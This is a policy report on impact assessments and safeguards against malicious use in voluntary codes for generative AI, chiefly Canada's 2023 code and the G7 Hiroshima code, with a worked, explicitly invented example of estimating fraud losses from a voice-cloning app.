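# Impact assessments and safeguards against malicious use in voluntary codes for general-purpose generative AI

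## What are the voluntary codes, and what do they say about safety?

A voluntary code for artificial intelligence is a published set of measures that an organisation may choose to sign publicly and that creates no legal duty by itself. Since the summer of 2023, governments have drawn up or brokered several of them for the companies behind systems such as ChatGPT, first in the United States, then in Canada, then through the G7 group of large economies, and later at international AI summits. The codes differ in length and ambition, but in most of them signatories promise, in some form, to work out what harm their systems could do, including in the hands of people who intend harm, and to take steps to reduce it.

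Canada's code of September 2023 makes that promise most explicitly. Its "Safety" principle has three measures, each one sentence long, so their meaning depends heavily on individual words.

### One system, many uses

The codes cover general-purpose generative AI systems, which produce text, images, sound, video or computer code and which people can use for many tasks. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department responsible for the Canadian code, explains the code's scope in *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct*. The code covers systems that organisations can adapt to a wide variety of uses, "including uses for which they were not specifically trained". The department's examples are ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney, Google's chatbot Bard (since renamed Gemini) and Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download.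 The code doesn't cover a grammar checker, even if it runs on similar technology, because it does one low-risk job.

Safety is hard to assess for general-purpose systems because they can do so many things. A seller could list most of what might go wrong with a grammar checker on one page, but not with a system that drafts emails, answers questions and writes software, because a system that can write a polite payment reminder can also write a convincing letter from a fake bank. In the code's preamble, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) attributed the "distinctly broad risk profile" of these systems to the breadth of their training data, their many potential uses and the scale of their deployment. The preamble's main example is deception through realistic video and imitated voices, in quantities that could damage elections and criminal courts. Limiting such a system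 to one purpose, such as answering customers' questions or searching company files, generally narrows the risks too.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, divides the risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Canada's safety principle is broad enough to cover all three, but it names only misuse, both "malicious" and "inappropriate".

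The final code does not define "malicious" or "inappropriate" use, but the consultation draft of August 2023, the Government of Canada's *Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI* (2023), gave examples of both. Malicious use is use with intent to harm, such as impersonating a real person or sending "spear phishing" messages, which are fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim. Inappropriate use is use outside the purposes for which a system is suitable, such as asking a language model for medical or legal advice, and it need not involve any intent to harm. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The draft suggested telling users clearly what a system can and cannot do, which might well help a patient seeking medical advice but would not stop a fraudster.

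### Canada's code

François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched the code in Montreal on 27 September 2023. The department had consulted on it from early August to mid-September and heard from 92 respondents, including businesses, academics and civil society groups. In an interview a week after the launch, Charles Morgan, a technology lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, called the process "remarkably opaque" and regretted the lack of broad public consultation (Gruske, 2023, *Businesses slow to sign on to Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI*). The consultation was broader than he suggested, but six weeks in late summer was a short time for it.

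The Government of Canada meant the code to be temporary. Its launch release, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), describes the code as a "critical bridge" to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that later died in Parliament.

The code has 18 measures under six principles: accountability (three measures), safety (three), fairness and equity (two), transparency (four), human oversight and monitoring (two), and validity and robustness (four). Which measures apply depends on what the organisation does and whether the public can use the system.

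Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023) separates developers from managers, and footnotes in a copy from November 2023 define the two activities. Developing includes choosing methods, collecting and processing data, and building and testing models. Managing includes putting a system into operation, setting its operating parameters, controlling access and monitoring its operation. (Other codes tend to call this second kind of organisation a "deployer".) A company that builds a chatbot and runs it as a product is both a developer and a manager. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems*, released in March 2025, gives the example of a company that buys a system to sort job applications. That company is a manager even if only its personnel department sees the system.

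Most of the measures apply to developers. Twelve of the 18 apply to the developer of any covered system, and 16 apply if the system is available for public use. Five apply to managers of any covered system, and six if the system is public. The extra measures for public systems are based on the idea that wide availability exposes a system to a wider range of harmful use, which seems right. They include outside audits, a free method for detecting content the system has generated, and published information about the system's limits.

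The department explained in the guide for managers that it had kept the measures general so that companies of different sizes could apply them in different ways, and that the guide was "not a checklist". This makes the code easier to sign, but it also makes it harder to tell when a signatory has failed to follow it.

### The three safety measures

Every signatory commits to performing a "comprehensive assessment of reasonably foreseeable potential adverse impacts", including the risks of inappropriate or malicious use. This measure applies to both developers and managers of public and non-public systems. Only two other measures in the code apply this broadly, and both concern risk management in general.

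The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" limits which impacts the assessment covers. In its ordinary sense, it means what a careful organisation could have anticipated with the knowledge available at the time. A company that sells voice cloning could be expected to foresee that someone would clone a grandson's voice to ask for money, but not a use that no one in the field had imagined. More uses become foreseeable over time, because everyone can foresee a type of attack once newspapers have reported it.

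"Adverse impacts" covers harm to the victim of a fake video who has never opened the app that made it, because the phrase isn't limited to physical injury or to people who use the system. The measure leaves out almost all procedure, including a list of impacts to consider, a method, a date for repeating the assessment, and any requirement to record the result or show it to anyone.

**Reduce.** Developers then implement "proportionate measures to mitigate risks of harm". The code's example is creating safeguards against malicious use. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that makes harmful use less likely or less damaging. Because the words "such as" come before the safeguards, on a strict reading a developer could reduce risk in some other way and still keep the promise. The code also gives no standard for judging what is "proportionate". Presumably a greater risk calls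 for a stronger measure, but the code sets no limit on residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

Developers also give guidance on appropriate use to "downstream" developers and managers, who build on the system or operate it, and tell them what has been done about the risks. Without this information, a manager's own assessment would be close to guesswork. For example, an insurer that puts another company's language model on its website has no direct way of knowing which kinds of request the model's developer tested.

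The consultation draft was stricter. Under it, developers and deployers would identify how a system might attract malicious use and "take steps to prevent this use from occurring". The final text replaces prevention with mitigation. This is arguably a more honest commitment, since no one can guarantee that a system able to write any email will never write a fraudulent one, but it is also much easier to meet. The draft also included a third role, the "operator", who would have shared the duty to prevent harmful inappropriate use. Under the final code's safety principle, managers have only a duty to assess, although a measure elsewhere in the code has them monitor the system and control its use.

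The code and the government's descriptions of it use different terms for the assessment. In the launch release, the Government of Canada wrote that, under the safety principle, organisations "will perform impact assessments" and take steps to mitigate risks. The phrase "impact assessment" doesn't appear in the code. The measure uses "comprehensive assessment", and the code's list of intended outcomes uses "risk assessments". A year later, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's briefing note for the minister, *Voluntary Code of Conduct for Advanced Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), used "due diligence" and tied it to the release of new versions, a trigger that isn't in the measure.

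The difference in wording may be loose drafting, but most people who work with regulation take an impact assessment to be a document that someone has written and approved, and that others can ask to read. Anyone who read only the press release would expect signatories to have such documents, yet a signatory relying on the code alone could hold a few thorough meetings and believe in good faith that it had done the job.

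### Duties under other headings

Many of the measures needed to fulfil the safety commitment are listed under other principles. The table shows the main ones and the organisations they apply to.

| Duty | Principle | Developers | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management framework, with policies and staff training | Accountability | All systems | All systems |
| Several lines of defence, including third-party audits before release | Accountability | Public systems only | No |
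| Published description of the steps taken to identify and reduce risks | Transparency | Public systems only | No |
| Varied testing before deployment | Validity and robustness | All systems | No |
| Red-teaming | Validity and robustness | All systems | No |
| Cyber-security assessment and protection | Validity and robustness | All systems | Public systems only |
| Monitoring for harmful uses or impacts | Human oversight and monitoring | No | All systems |
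| Database of reported incidents, with updates to the system as needed | Human oversight and monitoring | All systems | No |

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or behave harmfully. It's the most direct way to find out whether a safeguard against malicious use works, but developers' commitment to do it is listed under performance and reliability, and the safety principle doesn't mention it. Its stated aim is to "identify vulnerabilities".

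The audit is the only measure under which an outsider checks a system before release. In the draft, developers, deployers and operators were all to ensure internal and independent audits before and after a system went into operation. The final version keeps only the audit before release, and only for developers of public systems. The published description of risk measures is also limited to the steps a developer took to find and reduce risks, so a developer can comply without revealing what it found.

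Monitoring and the incident database work together. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of a system that provides inaccurate health advice. The manager notices the problem while monitoring the system and adjusts its own settings if that is enough to fix it. Otherwise, the manager reports the problem to the developer, who records the incident and updates the system. This requires the two companies to communicate, and it helps if both have signed the code.

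### Who has signed

Fourteen organisations were on the official list at the start of November 2023. The Government of Canada announced the rest in four batches: eight in December 2023, including IBM and the IT services company CGI, in *More organizations sign on to Canada's voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023); eight in May 2024, in *Eight organizations to join Canada's voluntary AI code of conduct* (2024); ten in November 2024, in *Even more organizations adopting Canada's voluntary code of conduct* (2024); and six in March 2025, in *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). This brought the total to 46, the same number as on the official list in June 2026.

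The signatories are a mixed group. They include Cohere, the Toronto company that develops large language models, and Resemble AI, which makes synthetic voices, a concern raised in the preamble. IBM, Intel, Salesforce, SAP Canada and Hewlett Packard Enterprise have also signed, along with one bank (CIBC), several payment companies (Mastercard, Interac, Nuvei) and Canada's three national AI institutes (Amii, Mila and Vector). Other signatories include a lobby group for Canadian technology firms, a charity for blind people and the body that regulates Quebec's real-estate brokers.

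OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Midjourney have not signed the code. They include the makers of all four systems that the government picked as good examples of what the code should cover: ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama.

Many of the 46 signatories appear to be managers, meaning organisations that run systems other companies have built. The safety principle doesn't require managers to create safeguards against malicious use. The list doesn't record the role in which each organisation signed, so it is hard to tell exactly how many are managers, but fewer than 46 organisations have promised to build such safeguards.

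The code's text has changed little since 2023. In the November 2023 copy, firms were to apply the measures "in advance of binding regulation" under the planned Act. By June 2026 those words had gone, and "firms" had become "organizations". The OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2026), an entry in its database of national AI policies last updated in July 2026, still lists the code with its six principles and 18 measures, so it has not been withdrawn. But it seems to have become less prominent. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, launched in June 2026, has a chapter on protecting Canadians that promises $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and a new certification programme for trustworthy AI products, but doesn't mention the code.

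### The G7's Hiroshima code

The G7 countries published a code a month after Canada launched its own, on 30 October 2023 according to the date on the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). It is named after the Hiroshima Process, a round of talks on generative AI that Japan ran during its G7 presidency that year. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* consists of 11 actions and describes itself as "voluntary guidance". It is for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", while Canada's code divides the work between developers and managers, but the Canadian department describes its measures as in line with the Hiroshima principles.

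Action 1 of the G7 code corresponds to Canada's assessment and mitigation measures. Organisations should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout development, including before and during deployment. Action 1 also includes procedural details that the Canadian measures omit. Testing should combine internal and independent external work, take place in secure environments, and happen at several checkpoints, "in particular before deployment". Developers should document what they do and keep the documentation up to date.

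The G7 text also has what Canada's lacks most conspicuously, a list of risks to look for:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the ways in which a system could make them easier to develop or use
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- dangers to health and safety, including from systems that can control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure
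- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy or other law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, community or field of activity

The G7 list makes it much harder for a developer that has read it to claim that nobody raised the risk of bioweapons. However, the G7 governments ask organisations to give attention to the listed risks only "as appropriate".

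Under Action 2, organisations monitor deployed systems for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and respond to what they find. The G7 governments encourage them to keep records of reported incidents and to help outsiders report problems, for instance by paying "bounties" for responsibly disclosed weaknesses. Canada's monitoring and incident measures are similar, but Canada assigns each task to a particular kind of organisation, while the G7 text leaves the tasks with the developer. The G7 text also softens nearly every clause with "where appropriate" or "encouraged".

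Under the G7 code, organisations should not build or release advanced systems in ways that help terrorists, encourage criminals to misuse them, or seriously endanger people's safety, security or human rights. The Canadian code has no equivalent passage. The G7 code describes such systems as "not acceptable" but includes no test for deciding which systems qualify.

Like the Canadian government, the G7 presented its code as interim guidance for companies while governments worked on more lasting rules. In their statement welcoming the code, the G7 leaders (2023) promised to review and update it as the technology changed.

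### The other codes

- **July 2023, United States:** President Joe Biden announced eight voluntary commitments by large AI companies. The Canadian draft cited them, and one developer, in Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, described the G7 code as building on them.
- **May 2024, Seoul:** Companies at an international AI summit made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which concern the most capable models of the day.
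- **July 2025, European Union:** The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary to sign but, as Nachez, in *AI for Everyone*, points out, linked to binding duties under the EU's AI Act.
- **February 2026, New Delhi:** Leading AI companies and Indian firms signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, one of the main results of that month's summit according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).
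- **November 2026, Paris:** Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere were among the signatories of the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) reports commitments to understand how people really use AI and to evaluate systems in more languages. Both would help someone assess a system's impact, but neither is a promise to prevent misuse, which sets the New Delhi text apart from the other codes.

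### What "voluntary" means in law

Industry Canada (1998), the predecessor of the department behind Canada's AI code, defined voluntary codes in a leaflet as "non-legislatively required commitments" that companies and other organisations make to influence or control behaviour. No statute requires anyone to sign the AI code, and the code sets no penalty for signatories that ignore it. The law firm MLT Aikins, in *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*, concludes that the code neither creates new legal obligations nor alters existing ones. Privacy law, consumer law and other existing laws still apply to signatories.

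Signing can still have legal consequences, because other laws may take a public promise into account. The clearest example is misrepresentation. "There's liability if you misrepresent what you do," Morgan told Gruske, and he advised clients to examine their own practices before signing anything. By that logic, a company that signs and then performs no assessment may be worse off than one that never signed.

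Negligence is a less direct route. *Voluntary Approaches, the Environment and the Law*, a study of Canadian environmental codes, explains that a claimant can use a company's failure to follow a relevant code as evidence that it was careless. This can weigh heavily even against a company that never agreed to the code, since a code can show what is reasonable practice in an industry. A company that followed the code can use that as evidence of due diligence. It is uncertain whether a court would treat the AI code this way. Its measures are so general that the two sides could argue at length about what following them involves.

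Industry Canada listed regulatory and civil liability among the possible results of breaking a voluntary code. It also warned that such codes may be insufficient on their own when the consequences of non-compliance are serious, such as when there is a risk of harm to health, safety or the environment.

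## What does an impact assessment of a general-purpose system involve?

Signatories of Canada's code promise a "comprehensive assessment" of the harm their systems could do, but the code doesn't specify how to carry one out. The basic method dates from 1969, when the United States passed a law requiring federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before going ahead. Governments have since adapted it to privacy, human rights, police technology and other areas. Reisman and colleagues proposed a version for algorithms in 2018, modelled on environmental assessments, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts.

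An impact assessment is a written judgement of whom a system could harm, how, how badly and how likely that harm is. It is meant to help an organisation decide what to do. Three voluntary documents supply most of the detail that the code leaves out.

The guide for managers from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada is the shortest, with nine suggestions for this measure, mostly about whom to involve and whom to worry about. The code's web page does not link to a similar guide for developers, although developers are the ones who promised to build safeguards.

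ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is strongest on procedure. The standard, published by two international standards bodies, covers who is responsible for the assessment, when to repeat it, who approves it and what to document, and it has a template at the back. It offers guidance and sets no requirements, so an organisation cannot be found non-compliant with it.

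NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as the "generative AI profile" or AI 600-1, is the most useful of the three on the harms themselves. NIST is the US government's standards and measurement agency. Its profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, from weapons information to confidently stated falsehoods, and then lists suggested actions in long tables.

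### From description to decision

To illustrate the steps, suppose a company is about to launch an app that makes realistic pictures and voices for anyone who signs up.

The company starts by describing the system and its users. Under ISO/IEC 42005, the description covers the system's functions and purpose, its data and models, and the places and languages in which people will use it. These details determine much of the risk assessment. The same voice model carries a different risk in a publisher's audiobook studio than in a free app, and an app that generates both faces and voices can help someone fake a video call.

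The company also has to work out where its own part of the system ends. The final draft of ISO/IEC's standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025) suggests that each organisation describe its role, such as model provider or product provider. That can be hard when a product combines several companies' work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says there is no standard way to list what a system depends on, which creates blind spots where one company's product joins another's.

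The next step is to list what people might do with the app. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada sorts the risks into those from intended uses, those from unintended but foreseeable uses (including malicious ones) and other operational risks. The app's intended uses might be birthday cards, advertisements and dubbing. A foreseeable misuse is a pupil faking a teacher's voice as a joke. Malicious uses include faking a call from a grandson in jail, a politician's endorsement or a nude picture of a colleague.

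People asked to brainstorm tend to name cases they have already read about, so safety engineers give them prompts. In the structured what-if technique, a group takes guidewords such as "timing" or "amount" and asks what would happen if each changed. For example, they might ask what would happen if someone made 5,000 clips in one night, or if a clip appeared on the eve of an election. Fishbone analysis starts with a harm and works back to its possible causes. Both techniques are standard in other industries, but Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

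The assessment should cover people the app could harm even if they never use it. The Canadian department suggests looking separately at vulnerable groups such as children, the elderly and historically marginalised people. ISO/IEC 42005 separates the people a system affects directly from other interested parties. For this app, they would include the person whose voice is copied, the person who answers the phone, the bank that has to deal with the claim, and the real grandson whom nobody believes the next time he calls. NIST points out that synthetic images of child abuse do indirect harm even when they resemble no real child, because they take up time that investigators could spend finding real victims.

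Then the company rates each harm. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and the Canadian guide adds reach, meaning how widely the harm spreads. The evidence can come from past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. But many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so Ziosi and colleagues warn that they may reflect what attracted publicity rather than what is most likely or most serious. Assessors should also follow NIST's suggestion to record the risks that nobody can measure and explain why, because a blank entry could be mistaken for zero risk.

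The company chooses safeguards against the worst combinations, perhaps by refusing requests that name public figures or by requiring proof that a speaker has agreed to have their voice copied. It then estimates the residual risk and decides whether to accept it. The estimate is harder to make than in a field like aviation, where engineers have long experience of which protections fail and how often. For the most capable AI models, Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence on how well safeguards work as "severely limited".

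Finally, someone has to sign the assessment. Under the Canadian guide, managers write down who has the authority to decide and how quickly the company should respond to a risk, and they keep the assessments in one place with incident reports and records of changes. ISO/IEC 42005 has separate clauses on approval and recording. A good record also includes the assumptions behind each rating and the date of each revision. If the grandson scam later spreads, such a record will show whether the company missed the risk or accepted it, and who made that decision.

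### An invented example in numbers

All the figures here are invented. The app has 2 million monthly users. Of these, 0.05%, or 1,000 people, try to impersonate someone, and each makes 20 attempts a month, for a total of 20,000. The safeguards stop 95% of them, so 1,000 get through. Of those, 2% cause someone to lose money, and the average loss is $5,000. The result is 20 losses and $100,000 a month:

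2,000,000 × 0.0005 × 20 × (1 − 0.95) × 0.02 × $5,000 = $100,000

Without safeguards, the same calculation gives $2 million. Risk managers call this the inherent risk and the $100,000 the residual risk.

If the safeguards stop 90% of attempts instead of 95%, the monthly loss doubles to $200,000, because 2,000 attempts get through instead of 1,000. At 99%, the loss would be $20,000. A company's announcement that it blocks "more than 90% of attempts" is therefore not very informative.

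The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are not:

| Input | Value | What the company knows before release | What it knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 2 million | A forecast | An exact count |
| Share who attempt impersonation | 0.05% | A guess | Only those it catches |
| Attempts by each of them | 20 | A guess | Only those it catches |
| Share of attempts stopped | 95% | A test result, for attacks that testers thought of | The number it blocks, but not the number it misses |
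| Share of the rest that cause a loss | 2% | A guess | Very little, since victims tend to go to their bank or the police |
| Average loss | $5,000 | An estimate from statistics on similar fraud | A somewhat better estimate |

Nobody can know before release how many users will be fraudsters, how hard they will try or how often they will succeed. If the estimate of each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true monthly loss could be from about $3,700 to $2.7 million.

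Testers can measure the block rate, but their estimate is still uncertain. If the safeguards stop 190 of 200 attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%, which puts the monthly loss anywhere between $60,000 and $180,000. This range also assumes that real fraudsters behave like testers, though fraudsters have more time and a stronger motive. The company can't fully resolve the uncertainty after release either, because an attempt that gets past the safeguards looks like any other customer making a clip.

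So the company shouldn't publicize the $100,000 estimate, but the calculation is still worth doing because it shows which guesses matter and what would change the answer. For example, helping banks stop half of the fraudulent payments would do as much good as raising the block rate from 95% to 97.5%.

The sum also leaves out harms that have no price. A fake nude picture may cost its victim no money and still be the worst harm the app causes in a month. A company that ranks its risks by financial loss would put that picture last.

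Researchers have built more careful versions of this calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario into parts and estimates each one as it would be without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgment. It then estimates how much risk language models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to a series of cyberattack scenarios, from phishing to espionage.

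### Total harm or added harm?

Those researchers subtract what would have happened anyway, but the invented calculation doesn't. If half of the app's fraudsters would otherwise have used a rival app, the first app is still involved in $100,000 of losses a month but adds only $50,000. The Canadian measure covers "potential adverse impacts" and doesn't specify which figure belongs in the assessment.

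There is a good case for assessing only the risk a system adds. If a fraudster can get the same fake voice elsewhere for free, keeping one more app off the market protects nobody. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It says a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favors measuring added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but in absolute numbers, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

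Choosing a baseline is the difficult part of an impact assessment, because the choice can determine the result. NIST notes in a footnote that calling something harmful always presumes a scenario that it makes worse. For a voice generator, that scenario could be a world without AI, the company's own previous version, or the products competitors already sell. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use all of these baselines and others.

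Suppose fraudsters use ten identical apps, and the fraud on each causes $100,000 a month in losses. Each company can truthfully report that its app adds almost nothing, because its fraudsters would move to one of the other nine. Together, the apps account for $1 million a month. Ziosi and colleagues call a related pattern the "boiling frog", in which total risk rises unnoticed because everyone compares their product with a baseline that is also rising. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" for developers to justify each new open-weight release by comparing it with the last.

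According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework formally allows the company to consider added risk relative to competitors when it justifies a deployment. This approach has some merit, since a careful company that holds back alone may lose customers to a careless one without making anyone safer. But it also gives every company a reason to match the carelessness it expects from its rivals.

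The comparison can also go out of date quickly. In July 2024 NIST cited research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did. That finding applied to the models of the time, and an assessor couldn't reuse it for a later model without testing again. According to the open-weight framework, most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools in the first place, so a claim that a model "adds nothing new" may not be based on any measurement.

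It is sensible to report both the added harm and the total harm, and to name the baseline. The added harm helps a company decide whether to release a system, while everyone else can use the total to see how large the problem has become. A company that reports only the added harm should at least have to show how it calculated it.

### What is "reasonably foreseeable"?

The standards bodies' definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse fits malicious use badly. In the final draft of 42005, the term means use that the developer didn't intend but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". The drafters adapted the wording from an older guide to safety standards. It works well for someone who stands on a chair to change a light bulb. It also covers a patient who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis, and the drafters took care to include children, elderly people and people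 with disabilities.

Read strictly, this definition could let a company leave out the grandson scam, because a fraudster isn't an intended user, except perhaps of an app that is open to everybody. The standard would probably cover the scam elsewhere, since it has a separate heading for unintended uses. The Canadian guide lists malicious uses explicitly, so it is the better text to follow here.

An assessment also needs a limit on which misuses a company must consider, since people can use a general-purpose system for almost anything. One option is to require it to consider only kinds of misuse that have already happened somewhere. Compliance is then easy to check, but the first attacks of any new kind go unexamined. NIST took roughly this approach when it limited its 12 risks to those with existing evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That is reasonable for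 a government reference document, but a developer about to release a new capability has less excuse, because it may be the only one that knows what the capability is.

A better approach is to reason from what the system can do. A company can see that a tool for copying voices will copy some of them without permission, and that a familiar voice makes people trust a caller. That is enough to foresee the type of harm and test for it, without predicting the script of the grandson call.

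Reasoning from capabilities has limits because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, developers often assess models early, while many harms appear only after other businesses have built the models into their products. Assessments therefore need updating, and the Canadian department suggests regular "horizon scanning" for new threats. Few of the largest developers have promised to do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that only Meta had committed to looking for new risks after deployment.

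Any scam can look predictable in hindsight. An honest company has little protection against this except a dated list of the misuses it considered and rejected as unlikely. Such a list can also be used as evidence against a dishonest company.

### How much is "comprehensive"?

An impact assessment of a general-purpose system can't cover every possible use. Evaluators can check whether software that sorts job applications treats men and women differently. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that for a general-purpose system they have to test broad abilities instead, such as reasoning or language understanding. But a reasoning score can't be used to predict how many pensioners will lose their savings to fraud.

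In practice, companies tend to call an assessment "comprehensive" if they have gone through a list, but the lists differ. NIST's has 12 risks. ISO/IEC 42005 discusses benefits and harms under eight headings, from accountability to environmental impact, and misuse in a separate clause, according to the contents of the Australian edition, Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025). The G7's code includes models that copy themselves, which are not among NIST's risks. A database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which the Canadian guide recommends, has more than 1,000 entries. No company could properly assess all of those for each product.

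Politics also affects the lists. NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the parent document of its generative AI profile, after the White House told it in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The profile has separate entries for information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. A company that relies on one government's list to define "comprehensive" may stop looking for misinformation after the revision, even though it will be just as harmful.

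A long list can also look complete when it isn't. Lists tend to cover what a model can do in more detail than how people get access to it. Ziosi and colleagues see this imbalance in many companies' safety frameworks. For the invented app, whether a new user can make hundreds of clips without giving a name or a credit card number may matter more than how lifelike the voices are.

A workable reading is that a comprehensive assessment covers every main category on at least one recognised list, follows the worst misuses from the user to the victim, and states what the assessors left out. Readers need the last part most, but it is the hardest for companies to accept because they are uncomfortable signing a statement that they did not look at something.

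### The paperwork problem

The company that writes the assessment chooses the list, the baseline and the guesses, and it makes money if the assessment supports a launch. In the invented example, an employee who changes the 2% to 1% halves the expected loss, and nobody can prove the change wrong. This can happen without anyone lying, if people who want to launch the product find the lower number more plausible.

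The legal scholar Andrew Selbst made the best-known version of this criticism in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He argued that only the firm has the information and expertise that an assessment needs, so it will inevitably have discretion over the result, and the arrangement depends on its good faith. Selbst was writing about assessments that the law might require. A voluntary code depends on good faith even more, because no regulator reads the assessment.

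Most governments have nonetheless settled for self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluating and verifying general-purpose AI. Only six were in binding law, and the party being evaluated usually carried out the evaluation. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes companies' internal risk assessments as essential for safety but insufficient for proper oversight. This seems about right, since only the company knows the system well enough to assess it, and outsiders therefore cannot easily correct its assessment.

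The documents still have some value. Writing a risk down makes it harder to ignore, and a record of decisions and reasons gives a later investigator or lawmaker somewhere to start. Selbst wanted to keep assessments and have regulators learn how technology firms work, including when they pause during development, so that the documents would fit what engineers do.

Critics also propose practical remedies, the oldest of which is to let outsiders take part. Reisman and colleagues designed their 2018 version for public agencies and wanted affected communities to be able to judge where, "or if", a system was acceptable, according to *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work. Today's guides recommend less outside involvement. The Canadian department recommends involving "diverse internal stakeholders" from departments such as legal, customer service and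 human resources. It also suggests workshops with "diverse stakeholders", who could include outsiders but don't have to. NIST's framework goes a little further. It calls for involving experts who didn't build the system, independent assessors, or both, and for consulting affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which lets the company decide how much to consult them.

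In a consultation, a victims' group can describe what a voice scam does to a family, but it can't verify a claimed block rate of 95%. That requires access to the system, which companies have little incentive to grant, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside developers, with the same access as staff who do similar work and a way to hold the company accountable for how it responds to their findings. This would answer much of Selbst's objection, but it would be expensive and makes more sense for a few leading laboratories than for a business that has added a chatbot to its website.

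The Canadian guide suggests that managers publish their risk findings in "de-identified" form, along with what they did about them. This should discourage the most convenient guesses, since a rival or a journalist might ask how the company arrived at its estimates. But an employee who knows that the public will read the document may leave out the most worrying scenario, and a detailed account of how to get past the safeguards would help people who want to misuse the system. A company could reasonably keep the attack details private and still publish its list of harms, its assumptions and its estimate of the remaining risk.

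Neither remedy does much good if the company would launch the app whatever the assessment found, so it is important to decide beforehand which results would lead to which decisions. NIST suggests minimum thresholds for a "go/no-go" decision and a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. For the invented app, the company might write down before testing that it won't launch if the safeguards stop fewer than 93% of attempts. If the result is 91%, it has to delay the launch or explain in writing why it changed the rule.

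Few companies have committed to risk limits that outsiders can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% on whether it defined its risk tolerance in verifiable terms. For most leading developers, then, a reader of the published framework can't tell what finding would have stopped a release.

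## When must the assessment be made, and can it stop a release?

A rule for stopping a release only helps if the company finishes its assessment before the release. Canada's code is vague about this. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists risk assessments and the mitigations needed for safe operation among the outcomes that signatories "commit to working to achieve", with the mitigations in place "prior to deployment". This implies that the assessment comes first, since a company can't choose safeguards against risks it hasn't looked for. But the assessment measure itself sets no deadline, so a signatory that assessed a product only after launching it could arguably comply with the measure even though it had missed the outcome.

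Under other measures, which have clearer timing, developers test their systems in varied ways before deployment, and developers of public systems commission outside audits before release. An auditor would presumably ask to see the assessment, so the audit works as an indirect deadline. Managers have no audit to prepare for. In its guide for them, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends due diligence before deployment, regular risk reviews afterwards and new tests after significant updates, but does not specify how often the reviews should take place.

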